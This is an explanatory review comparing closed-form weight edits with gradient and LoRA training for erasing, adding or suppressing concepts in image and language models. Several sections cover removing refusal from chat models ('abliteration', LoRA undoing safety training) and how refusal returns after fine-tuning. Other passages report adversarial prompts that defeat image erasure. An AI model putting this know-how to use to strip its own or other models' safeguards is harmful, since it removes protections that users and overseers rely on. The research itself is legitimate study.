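Ziv and Sharif's experiments show how much erasure depends on the loss. DICE's loss includes a term that keeps the edited model's predictions close to the model's predictions before erasure. When they replaced those earlier predictions with the standard training target for such models and kept the same adapters, the NudeNet rate on SD3.5 Turbo rose from 3.2% to 12.5%.

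UCE was at a disadvantage in these tests. The newer models have no separate cross-attention layers for it to edit, so Ziv and Sharif applied it to the projection layers through which text first enters the image generator. They also tuned the methods for the new models by searching over guidance strengths and learning rates, which UCE's formula doesn't include. UCE barely changed general picture quality. On Flux Schnell its quality score was 0.2908, compared with 0.2909 without erasure and 0.2796 for ESD. A stronger edit might therefore have removed more.

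None of the methods held up well against adversarial prompts optimised for each few-step model. UCE's models produced nudity for 80% to 88% of these prompts, EraseAnything's for 73% to 85%, ESD's for 55% to 76% and DICE's for 27% to 50%. With another set of adversarial prompts, SPEED and UCE did about as well as ESD on Flux Schnell, with rates of 68% to 70%.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes a dilemma with closed-form edits, in which weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones damage the images. It proposes BLOCK, which trains a replacement for the layer that passes text information into the image generator. The replacement learns to reproduce the old layer's outputs by combining a few features at a time, and the developer then redirects the features that represent the unwanted concept. On Flux, BLOCK's accuracy at removing art styles was up to 21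 percentage points higher than that of the other methods tested. BLOCK uses gradient training, but its objective is local because no gradients pass through the image generator.

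## Which kind works better in language models?

Neither kind consistently does better in published comparisons on language models. Edits whose last step is a formula often do better at deleting facts that a model learned in pretraining, while trained methods do better at deleting newly taught facts and at bringing a concept into a model's answers. The two performed about equally in an early test on refusal. Most of these studies change the data, objective, layers and rank along with the method of computing the update.

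### Forgetting facts

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods for changing facts can also delete them. They replaced the answer to each unwanted question with a sentence such as "I don't know". In one test they deleted 40 of 217 facts about authors and the wider world, which the models had learned in pretraining. In another they deleted 20 of 400 facts about invented contracts, which they had taught the models by fine-tuning. They used the remaining questions to test what the models still knew.

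The study covers five editing methods. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use gradient descent to find the target outputs, then compute their weight updates with a formula. GRACE keeps its corrections in a codebook and WISE keeps them in an additional set of parameters, so neither is a closed-form edit of the model's weights.

Li and colleagues compared these with four gradient-based methods:

- Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the facts to forget.
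- Gradient difference does the same while lowering the loss on facts to keep.
- KL minimisation also raises the loss on the facts to forget, but penalises changes to the original model's predictions on facts to keep.
- A version of DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model towards "I don't know" answers.

They don't present any of the four as a LoRA method, so the study compares editing with gradient training in general.

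They measured recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. Their overall score is one minus recall on the deleted facts, plus recall on the facts to keep. A perfect score is 2. A score near 1 usually means that the model forgot almost nothing or almost everything. The table gives this score, calculated from their recall figures.

| Method | Llama 2, pretrained facts | Mistral, pretrained facts | Llama 2, new facts | Mistral, new facts |
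|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| GRACE | 1.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| DPO | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |

On pretrained facts, AlphaEdit and WISE beat every gradient-based method on Llama 2. AlphaEdit led again on Llama 3.1 with 1.33, ahead of WISE with 1.23 and DPO with 1.17. On Mistral, however, gradient difference did better than both AlphaEdit and WISE, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that these two beat every gradient-based method doesn't hold for all three models. AlphaEdit also worked best on rephrased questions. On Llama 2, rephrasing raised recall of deleted facts from 0.08 to 0.14 under AlphaEdit and from 0.30 to 0.42 under gradient difference.

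Gradient-based methods worked better on the invented contracts in both models. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and newly taught knowledge differently. Another possible explanation is that AlphaEdit protects inputs sampled from general text, which contains nothing about these contracts, so an edit to one contract can also affect the others. A run with 40 contract questions on Llama 2 fits this explanation, because AlphaEdit reduced recall to 0.01 on the contracts it should have kept, while recall on real-world facts was still 0.73. On Mistral, however, recall on real-world facts also fell, to 0.02.

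Gradient difference also had more information because it trained on examples of what to keep. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair to the editing methods. The extra information can't be the whole explanation, since gradient ascent had no such examples and still beat AlphaEdit on the contracts.

How researchers apply a formula can matter as much as the formula itself. ROME and MEMIT badly damaged the models when they made many edits. Li and colleagues had 80 facts to delete, and merged the questions in groups of five to make 16 edits, which was possible because many questions can share the answer "I don't know". ROME then scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, about level with AlphaEdit (1.64) and gradient difference (1.60). To save computation, Li and colleagues also estimated the statistics of ordinary inputs for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from only 1,000 samples. AlphaEdit's developers had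 used 100,000, so AlphaEdit may be capable of better results than these.

### Removing the old output as well

MEMIT's objective rewards the model for producing the new output, but has no term that measures how much of the old output remains. In the earlier ROME example, the edit changed an output from (1.2, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and the two vectors still have a cosine similarity of 0.55.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, add a term that penalises this overlap. Let the columns of K_f be the keys of the facts to delete, M_f their old outputs, M_n a neutral target and K₀ the keys to protect. The goal is to minimise

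‖M_fᵀW′K_f‖² + ‖W′K_f − M_n‖² + ‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖²

The first term is zero when every new output is perpendicular to all the old ones. Lin and colleagues make the outputs perpendicular by setting W′ = DW, where D starts with a projection that removes every direction spanned by the old outputs. The rest of D comes from a least-squares formula. ZeroUnlearn therefore includes a projection edit that uses the old outputs as its concept directions. In the example, the target (0, 0.8) isn't perpendicular to the old output, so the new output can get no closer to it than (−0.37, 0.55).

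The projection applies to every input, so each deleted fact can remove one output direction from the matrix. Deleting 50 facts removes at most 50 of the 3,072 dimensions in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, but deleting 1,000 could remove almost a third. For larger deletions, Lin and colleagues propose a second version, which protects other keys as AlphaEdit does but finds its update by gradient descent.

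They also trained a gradient-based baseline, NPO (negative preference optimisation), on the same three matrices that ZeroUnlearn edits. The table shows results for a dataset of factual statements. The first two columns measure how much the model retains the deleted answers, so lower is better. The model should keep the related facts, and lower perplexity is better.

| Facts and method | Deleted answers | Deleted answers, rephrased questions | Related facts | Perplexity |
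|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, NPO in the same three layers | 17.0% | 18.3% | 17.9% | 12.92 |
| 50, NPO in all layers | 16.4% | 18.2% | 18.4% | 13.03 |
| 50, ZeroUnlearn formula | 0.4% | 4.6% | 14.9% | 13.06 |
| 1,000, ZeroUnlearn formula | 6.7% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 14.25 |
| 1,000, ZeroUnlearn by gradient descent | 0.0% | 5.1% | 12.4% | 13.05 |

In the 1,000-fact test, the unedited model gave the original answers an average probability of 22.1%. NPO hardly lowered this figure, even when it could change every layer. The choice of layers therefore doesn't explain its failure, but the objective or too little training might.

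The formula's large advantage is also specific to this dataset. On a question-answering set called zsRE, the figure for deleted answers was 30.8% after NPO in the same layers and 27.9% after ZeroUnlearn. On the easiest level of RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, it fell from 39.7% to 35.7% with ZeroUnlearn and to 35.9% with NPO in all layers. The 0.2-point difference between the two methods is far smaller than the variation between runs.

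In the table, gradient descent looks better than the formula at 1,000 facts. On zsRE, however, the formula removed more, leaving 20.7% compared with 25.3% for gradient descent, but it also did more damage. Neither result isolates the effect of gradient descent, because the two versions of ZeroUnlearn minimise different objectives.

The second version's objective also has an exact solution. Lin and colleagues avoid computing it because their formula would require inverting a matrix with d² rows, or about 9.4 million for d = 3,072. But the objective is convex, so gradient descent approaches the same minimum. Diagonalising two much smaller matrices would also give that minimum, because the equation then separates into independent parts. Whether this edit counts as closed-form therefore depends on which solver a developer uses.

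The same editing method can also produce very different results across studies. ROME destroyed most of what the models knew in Li and colleagues' main test, but it changed almost nothing in Lin and colleagues' test with 1,000 facts, where the answers it was meant to delete still had an average probability of 21.9%.

### Do deleted facts remain in the hidden states?

A model can stop giving an answer while its hidden states (its internal activations) still carry the information. Lin and colleagues looked for signs of this by recording an edited layer's outputs for the deleted facts and plotting them in two dimensions. The points overlapped heavily with the original model's after MEMIT or AlphaEdit, but formed a separate cluster after ZeroUnlearn.

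The overlap suggests that MEMIT and AlphaEdit leave much of the internal encoding in place, but it doesn't prove that anyone could recover the facts. A two-dimensional plot shows only the directions in which the points vary most, and the answer may depend on others. ZeroUnlearn's separate cluster is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the method's formula forces the layer's new outputs to be perpendicular to the old ones. A better test would be to train a classifier to recover the deleted answers from the activations at every layer, since unedited layers may still carry them.

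Gradient training has a similar problem. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between suppressing a behaviour, weakening its internal representation and truly forgetting it, which it defines as matching a model retrained without the data. It reports that gradient ascent leaves the underlying representations largely intact, and that none of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. It puts low-rank adapters and localised model editing in the same family because both restrict where or how the weights can change.

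### Bringing a concept into the answers

The largest comparison of computed and trained directions, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), is about adding concepts. It tested whether methods could make a model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each of these four settings had 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

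A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a fluent answer that is irrelevant to the request scores zero.

The difference in averages was among the best methods for detecting a concept. It ranked a text containing the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. But it was much worse than LoRA at steering, averaging 0.239 compared with 0.615, even though Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for the computed vector for each concept, while their LoRA adapters had no adjustable strength.

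Training alone doesn't explain LoRA's lead, because a single vector trained on the same concepts averaged only 0.026. The follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, shows how much such a result depends on the training procedure. In it, Wu and colleagues varied the vector's strength during training, searched more widely for good settings and compared three losses. The language-modelling loss trains the model to predict answers that contain the concept. BiPO and the group's own RePS train it to raise the probability of these answers relative to ordinary ones. BiPO, unlike RePS, also keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

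| What researchers add to the model | Average score over the four settings |
|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.239 |
| One trained vector, language-modelling loss, first paper | 0.026 |
| One trained vector, language-modelling loss, follow-up | 0.650 |
| One trained vector, BiPO | 0.192 |
| One trained vector, RePS | 0.720 |
| LoRA, language-modelling loss, first paper | 0.615 |
| LoRA, language-modelling loss, follow-up | 0.640 |
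| LoRA, RePS | 0.714 |

A single trained vector does worse than the computed one when trained with BiPO. With either of the other losses in the follow-up, it does about as well as LoRA, although the follow-up's LoRA adapters had rank 4 and acted in four layers. On larger Gemma 3 models, the trained vector did clearly better than LoRA, scoring 1.269 against 0.982 with RePS on the 27-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues note that a longer search for good settings might have helped LoRA.

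Replacing the vector computed from the difference in averages with a well-trained one in the same layer raises the average score from 0.239 to 0.650. Replacing the trained vector with a LoRA adapter changes the score by only 0.01. LoRA's advantage over the computed vector therefore comes mostly from finding a better vector, not from the adapter's ability to respond differently to each input. But the follow-up reused the first paper's score for the computed vector, so that vector did not benefit from the new search for settings.

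Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, found the same pattern on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks with 18 language models. They trained one constant vector per layer, which averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for a rank-8 LoRA adapter and 62.0% for the unadapted models. They also replaced trained adapters with their average effect, the same for every input. This kept 88% of the adapters' gain for traits such as answering in a given language or persona, and 74% for arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, that the models couldn't have learned beforehand. A constant vector should therefore be enough for many behaviours that a model already has, but these tests don't show whether it can remove a behaviour.

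A computed average can be unreliable when a concept changes activations differently across examples. Suppose adding the concept changes half the activations by (1, 0) and the other half by (−0.6, 0.8). The average change is (0.2, 0.4), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when the individual activation differences had higher cosine similarity with their average.

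Directions found in other ways can also score much higher than they did in their first test. Directions from sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165 on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled these directions with a new supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. The autoencoder's training doesn't target any particular concept, so here the improvement came from choosing the right direction.

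### Keeping a concept out

Suppressing a concept is closer to erasure than adding one is, but there is less evidence about it. In the follow-up, Wu and colleagues rewrote requests to invite the concept, then gave higher scores to answers that avoided it. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the vector trained with RePS scored 1.031 out of 2, and the one trained with the language-modelling loss scored 0.940. Instructing the model to avoid the concept scored higher than both, at 1.258. The group did not try the difference in averages or LoRA on this task, so the benchmark's ranking for adding concepts may not apply to removing them.

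Refusal provides an older test of removal. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* described its rank-one weight edit as "simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning". The paper identified a refusal direction in 13 chat models but compared the edit directly with fine-tuning in only one, which has 8 billion parameters. In that model, both the edit and a LoRA adapter almost eliminated refusal. The paper's wider comparison was with methods that change the prompt rather than the weights.

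The claim is therefore about effort, not how much each method removes. The researchers had to collect and filter example answers to train the adapter, while the formula needed none. The two edits also differed in objective and rank. Refusal was close to zero under both, so the test couldn't have detected a moderate difference in how thoroughly they removed it.

A computed direction may also work unusually well for refusal. Chat models learn to refuse many different requests in much the same way, so the examples used to compute the direction may be more consistent than those for an arbitrary AxBench concept. Removing a behaviour may also be easier than adding one well, since blocking a signal the behaviour depends on can be enough.

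### A controlled comparison

None of these studies holds the data, layers, rank and objective fixed while changing only how the update is computed. An experiment on long-windedness could do this. Researchers would take one chat model and one set of paired rambling and terse answers, choose the matrices to edit, allow a rank-one update to each, and then produce four edits.

| Edit | Directions | Strength | Goal |
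|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Projection formula | Computed from averages | Set by the formula | No output along r |
| 2. Adapter with a local goal | Trained | Trained | No output along r |
| 3. Computed directions | Computed from averages | Trained | Terse answers |
| 4. Adapter with an end-to-end goal | Trained | Trained | Terse answers |

Edits 1 and 2 differ only in how the researchers compute them. The local loss should penalise any output along r and, much more weakly, the size of the change to each matrix. The projection formula then gives almost exactly the best solution, as long as the recorded inputs span the input space. If the trained adapter still behaves differently, the cause must be the optimiser, the starting values or too little training. In the one-layer examples earlier, small starting values brought an adapter close to the formula's answer, so any difference here should be small.

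Edits 2 and 4 have the same form but different goals, so comparing them measures what an end-to-end objective adds. Edits 3 and 4 have the same goal, but edit 3 trains only the strengths and takes its directions from the averages, while edit 4 trains both. If edit 3 does as well as edit 4, the averages already give good directions and the formula only gets the strengths wrong. A fifth edit, an ordinary LoRA adapter of higher rank, would show whether the rank-one limit matters.

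Meral and colleagues show how to apply this kind of control in their work on image and video generators. They compared constant vectors with a LoRA adapter that had the same number of trainable parameters, and fitted both on the same samples for the same number of updates. On three models they detected no difference in how much of a reward-trained model's improvement each method recovered. On a fourth, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the improvement and the adapter 69.7%. The adapter did better at teaching a model a subject it couldn't already draw. An experiment on erasure should therefore include several concepts and not assume that results for adding a behaviour also hold for removing it.

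The edits should also be compared when they are equally disruptive. Researchers could scale each update up and down, measure the model's loss on ordinary text, and compare how often its output rambles at the same loss. They should try the same number of settings for each edit. Testing a random direction scaled in the same way would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all, which mattered in Zhu's repairs to image generators.

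The researchers would test whether the improvement carries over to requests they did not use to build the edits, and would train classifiers on the activations to test whether the concept remains inside the model. They would need many concepts to detect small differences. If the gap between two edits has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across concepts, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.013 with 500 concepts. With 20 concepts it would be about 0.067, which is larger than the difference between LoRA and a well-trained vector on AxBench.

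## What does each cost, what else does it change, and does it last?

A closed-form edit usually takes less computation than training an adapter, but neither takes much for a single concept. Both methods can change behaviour unrelated to the concept, and later training can bring back the concept in either case.

### Computation, memory and data

In the forward pass, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. In full fine-tuning, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it calculates gradients for both the activations and the weights. LoRA skips the gradients for the frozen weights, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

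Suppose a developer wants to make a 7-billion-parameter chat model less long-winded. To find the direction for a projection edit, the developer might run the model on 128 pairs of rambling and terse answers, which takes 256 forward passes. Applying the formula then takes about four operations for each weight it changes, which is less compute than running the model on two more tokens.

LoRRA needs three forward passes of the original model for each example, plus a forward and a backward pass of the adapted model. With 1,280 examples, the most that Zou and colleagues used, this equals 6,400 forward passes, 25 times as many as the projection edit needs. If each answer has 500 tokens and the graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the projection edit takes about 18 seconds and LoRRA takes about seven and a half minutes.

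Searching for good settings can take more compute than either method. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited models to give shorter answers and found that using one strength for every layer could produce degenerate text, so they searched for a separate strength for each layer. If a developer tries 100 settings and generates 100 answers of 200 tokens for each, the model writes 2 million tokens, whereas it read only 128,000 to find the direction in the example above.

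Published timings depend on the number of concepts as well as the method. RECE takes about three seconds to erase a concept from an image generator. MEMIT took about nine hours to edit 10,000 facts, or about three seconds per fact, including a gradient search for each. Liu and Zhang needed less than seven minutes to retrain an edited image generator on one object. These groups used different models and hardware, so their timings allow only a rough comparison of speed.

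LoRA has also removed most of the difference in memory between fine-tuning and closed-form edits. Full fine-tuning with Adam stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight. At two bytes each for the weight and its gradient and four for each average, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 840 gigabytes. According to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, LoRA needs about 70 to 80 gigabytes for a model of this size if the weights are compressed to 8 bits, and at least 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Most of this memory holds the model, since the compressed weights take up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. A developer also has to load the model to find a concept direction for a closed-form edit.

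The backward pass still needs extra memory because the training program has to keep activations from the forward pass. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, storing one two-byte vector per layer for each token in 16 texts of 512 tokens takes about 2.1 gigabytes, and training usually stores several such vectors per layer. A program that only computes an average can discard each activation after adding it to a running total. The formula also needs only one weight matrix at a time.

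How much data a method needs depends more on its objective than on whether it uses a formula. UCE and ESD can both start from just a concept's name, while ELM needs texts about the concept. Fine-tuning on example answers takes more preparation because someone has to write or generate the answers and check them.

### The argument over baselines

The 2024 forum post that started the argument over credit also started one over usefulness. Neel Nanda, who supervised the refusal research, described it as a test of whether knowledge of a model's internals could help with a real task. One commenter didn't see a useful improvement on existing methods. Rohin Shah agreed that the work was not close to beating well-tuned standard methods. But he valued that the group had succeeded on a problem of practical importance, rather than just searching a model for anything that looked interpretable.

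Nanda argued that a cheaper way to remove refusal would be a real result, but he wanted more benchmarking before claiming confidently that the projection edit was cheaper. A sceptical commenter doubted that anyone who had carefully tuned a fine-tuning setup would then pick the projection edit as the best technique. Another replied that fine-tuning can be laborious and expensive, and asked for evidence that it worked better.

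In a further reply, Nanda acknowledged that the group hadn't really examined this question, but guessed that the edit would be the better choice when there isn't enough memory for a backward pass or compute is very limited. Nanda was content to call the edit a partial success even if it was a bit worse than fine-tuning.

In the later conference paper's one direct comparison, the edit and a LoRA adapter both almost eliminated refusal, so the paper did not settle the matter. The calculations above support Nanda's claim about computation, but the difference in memory matters only when a model barely fits on the available hardware. For one model and one concept, saving the developer's time may matter more than saving computation or memory, since with the edit the developer doesn't have to prepare answers or choose a learning rate.

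Prompting is an alternative to both methods. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked best and fine-tuning second best. Prompting also needs no change to the weights, but that makes it a poor way to erase a concept from a model that others can download, because they can leave the prompt out.

The projection edit then became popular under the name "abliteration". In a follow-up comment, Nanda counted more than 2,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nanda didn't know why people preferred the technique to fine-tuning, but took its popularity as a sign that it beat the baselines on some measure. In a later comment, Nanda gave the number as about 5,000, with three of the models downloaded more than 100,000 times each.

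Nanda also admitted underestimating demand, having assumed before publication that anyone who wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one. In hindsight, Nanda thought the edit spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good libraries and tutorials. Nanda still believed that such models would have been available without the edit.

These counts are evidence that abliteration is convenient, but not that it gives better results. They leave out models whose publishers removed refusals by fine-tuning, so they don't show which method is more common. Some models called "abliterated" may also have had both kinds of edit. Nanda believed that abliteration often includes a short round of preference training after the projection, to repair any damage.

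### Effects on unrelated decisions

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that its edit has minimal effect on other capabilities. A capability test measures whether a model can do a task, but an edit could also change a model's inclinations, such as how optimistic it is. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes using a task unrelated to refusal.

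Fafuła asked four models to predict whether a share price would rise or fall over the following week. The models were Gemma 4 and Qwen3, each in its original form and in a version from which the same publisher had removed refusals. Each model played a fund's research director and received analysts' reports and a transcript of a debate between experts. It had to give a prediction, a confidence level and a one-sentence criticism of its own decision. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five samples for each case, for a total of 21,600 predictions.

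Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so Fafuła treated consistent differences between the two versions of a model as differences in inclination, not skill. The original models never refused the task, so the edited ones could not refuse it less often. Fafuła also preregistered three predictions, publishing them before collecting the data. The table shows how the edited models differed from the originals.

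| Measure | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered and confirmed |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Words of doubt, per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 | Exploratory |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 | Exploratory |

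The increase in optimism is the best-supported result, with 95% intervals of 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Both versions of each model were given the same evidence, so the mostly rising prices during the test can't explain the difference. In weeks when the market fell, the edited models were also more optimistic, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

Contrary to Fafuła's prediction, confidence moved in opposite directions in the two families. The fall in Gemma is tiny, but its interval excludes zero, and the share of its predictions with a confidence of at most 0.60 rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła had preregistered a test for a drop in predictions with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but hardly any model gave such low figures before or after the edit. The reversal is therefore exploratory and needs to be tested again. The result for words of doubt is also exploratory,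 because Fafuła fixed the list of those words only after collecting data.

General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation. Every answer had the required format, and the Qwen models followed the other instructions equally well before and after the edit. Gemma named a specific event that would change its conclusion in 85% of answers after the edit, down from 95%. Although the edited Gemma model reported less confidence, it didn't become less decisive, since all four models were about equally consistent when Fafuła repeated the same case five times.

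Overlapping directions could explain why one kind of edit has opposite effects. Suppose stated confidence depends on the component of the activations along some direction o. Projecting out the refusal direction r changes that component from o · h to

o · h − (r · h)(r · o)

If activations on this task average 5 units along r, and r · o is 0.1 in one model and −0.1 in the other, the edit lowers the confidence component by 0.5 in the first and raises it by 0.5 in the second. Fafuła proposes measuring the overlap between r and o but hasn't done so. If the explanation is right, protecting o during the edit should reduce the effect. Kim and colleagues protected other directions in this way.

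The study also shows how easily other differences between the original and edited models can be mistaken for side effects of the edit. The edited Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, the file that formats prompts for the model, which garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original template. In an earlier pilot, the two versions of a model had been compressed with different software, and the edited version appeared to have lost its low-confidence answers. With uncompressed Gemma models, such answers became more common after the edit.

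Even in the clean data, the effects may not come from projection alone, because the publisher has not fully disclosed its procedure and may have used other steps. The results therefore apply to these published models, and attributing them to the formula alone would require a new test with known edits. Fafuła also tested only one task in one language and didn't include models edited along random directions, even though Zhu's repairs to image generators showed that random edits can have large effects.

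Fafuła didn't test any models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning, so the results don't show which method has more side effects. Fine-tuning isn't necessarily more precise than a closed-form edit. Fafuła cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made a model misbehave much more broadly. In image generators, fine-tuning with ESD changed pictures of unrelated subjects slightly more than UCE's closed-form edit did.

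A fair test would also train an adapter to the same refusal rate and run it on the same 1,080 cases, with five samples per case. Fafuła has published the prompt and all the decisions but not the analysts' reports and debates, so other researchers would need to get access to those or use a new task.

### Does a closed-form edit survive later training?

People often fine-tune a model again after downloading it. Glass and colleagues tested whether closed-form edits survive later fine-tuning that isn't meant to undo them. They made two separate edits to each of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusal and the other made answers shorter.

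To suppress refusal, they used the full projection edit on the three Llama models. On Qwen3 and SOLAR they used a partial version, with a different strength for each layer. To shorten answers, they amplified a direction for brevity, d, in all five models:

W′ = W + a ddᵀW

This multiplies the component of the matrix's output along d by 1 + a, whether that component is positive or negative. It strengthens an existing signal for brevity but can't create one. Glass and colleagues measured the effect on requests for very brief answers to questions that would normally invite long explanations.

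They then trained every edited model in two ways, changing all the weights each time:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. They used 1,024 steps on a general instruction dataset in which, by their estimate, about 0.1% of the answers were refusals.
- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) has the model write its own answers and trains it towards those that a separate reward model scores highly. They ran it for about 420 steps on a dataset with a similar share of prompts that call for refusal.

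The first table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised training | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR, 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

The second gives the average length of 300 answers, in tokens.

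| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised training | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR, 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

Glass and colleagues calculate how much of each edit's effect remained after further training. In Llama 3.1, the edit lowered refusal by 95 percentage points, from 96% to 1%. After supervised training, refusal was still 45 points below the original, so 47% of the effect remained. On average across the five models, 31% of the effect on refusal and 73% of the effect on length remained after supervised training. After RLHF, 98% of the effect on refusal and all of the effect on length remained.

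After the same RLHF training, the unedited models' answers averaged 95.9 tokens and the edited models' averaged 59.4, so RLHF alone didn't make the answers short. These tests don't show that RLHF is generally gentler than supervised training, because the two runs used different data and settings. RLHF may have restored little refusal because it trains the model on answers the model itself writes, and a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward.

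Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit weakens when the new data counteract it. This fits the averages, since the supervised data contained direct examples of refusal but little that encouraged long answers. SOLAR fits less well, because it lost the whole effect on length even though the data hardly counteracted it. Qwen3 also lost most of the effect, but the loss was only about 10 tokens because its answers were short to begin with.

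SOLAR and Qwen3, the two models with the partial version of the refusal edit, lost the most of it. They also lost the most of the length edit, which was the same kind in all five models. This suggests that the difference comes from the models and not from the partial version being less durable. Glass and colleagues didn't vary the share of refusals in the data, which would be necessary to isolate the data's effect.

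### How can behaviour return while the edit stays?

If training had simply undone the edit, the matrices would write along the refusal direction as strongly as they did before the edit. The length of the row vector rᵀW measures how strongly a matrix W writes along a unit direction r. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the projection edit changed rᵀW from (1.2, 0.8), which has a length of 1.44, to zero. If later training brought the length back to 0.0144, it would have restored 1% of the original strength.

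In the supervised runs that removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect, the restored strength averaged 1.0% and never exceeded 1.9%. Across all 20 runs, which cover both edits and both kinds of training, it averaged 0.4%. A second measure compares the whole change made by later training with the whole change made by the edit. By this measure, training reversed at most 0.79% of any edit, and 0.09% on average. Runs in which more of the behaviour returned did not reliably restore more of the weights.

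Training changed the matrices 2.9 times as much along the edited direction, r, as along random directions. But the new row vector was almost perpendicular to the old one, with an average cosine of 0.071, so the matrices had started to write weakly along r in response to different inputs.

Most of the recovered behaviour must come from elsewhere in the network, and the two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives (2, 1), which has 2 units along r = (0.6, 0.8) and 1 unit along the perpendicular direction s = (0.8, −0.6). Suppose a later layer takes the dot product of this output with r and starts a rambling answer when the result is 2. The projection edit changes the output to (0.8, −0.6), so the result is 0. If training then makes that layer use r + 2s instead of r, the result is 2 again, and the rambling returns for this input even though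 the edited matrix hasn't changed.

In this example the later layer makes the whole correction, but gradient descent usually spreads a correction over every weight that can help. If 250 routes through the network, including the edited one, affect the behaviour equally strongly, each supplies 1/250, or 0.4%, of a small correction. Real routes differ in strength, so the match with the measured average is a coincidence, but the calculation shows why training tends not to concentrate the correction on the edited weights.

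Glass and colleagues haven't identified the routes their models used. They suggest that a model that has already learned to refuse may reuse existing circuits (groups of components that work together on a task) instead of building new ones. Developers have produced a similar effect deliberately. According to Glass and colleagues, two earlier defences train a model so that it still has a refusal direction, but removing that direction no longer stops it from refusing.

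If this account is right, repeating the original edit after fine-tuning would achieve little. In the Llama models, which had the full projection, the edited matrices wrote almost nothing along r, so the formula would have almost nothing to remove. A developer would have to look for a new direction in the retrained model. Glass and colleagues expect this but haven't tried repeating the edit or looking for a new direction. They recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training, because finding the edit intact in the weights doesn't show that it still works.

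### Does an erasure made by training last longer?

Glass and colleagues did not include models trained to behave the same way, such as one fine-tuned to be brief. They used full fine-tuning for the later training because they considered it the worst case for an edit. They expect the edited weights to survive later LoRA training too, since an adapter has less freedom to change them. But that would be only weak evidence that the behaviour lasts, because an adapter in a later layer could change it without altering the edited weights.

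The closest comparison is Liu and Zhang's work on image generators. Short retraining restored much of what ESD and UCE had removed, and neither method was more durable in every test. The recovery rates aren't comparable with those of Glass and colleagues, because Liu and Zhang designed their retraining to bring the concept back, while Glass and colleagues used data that only happened to oppose the edits.

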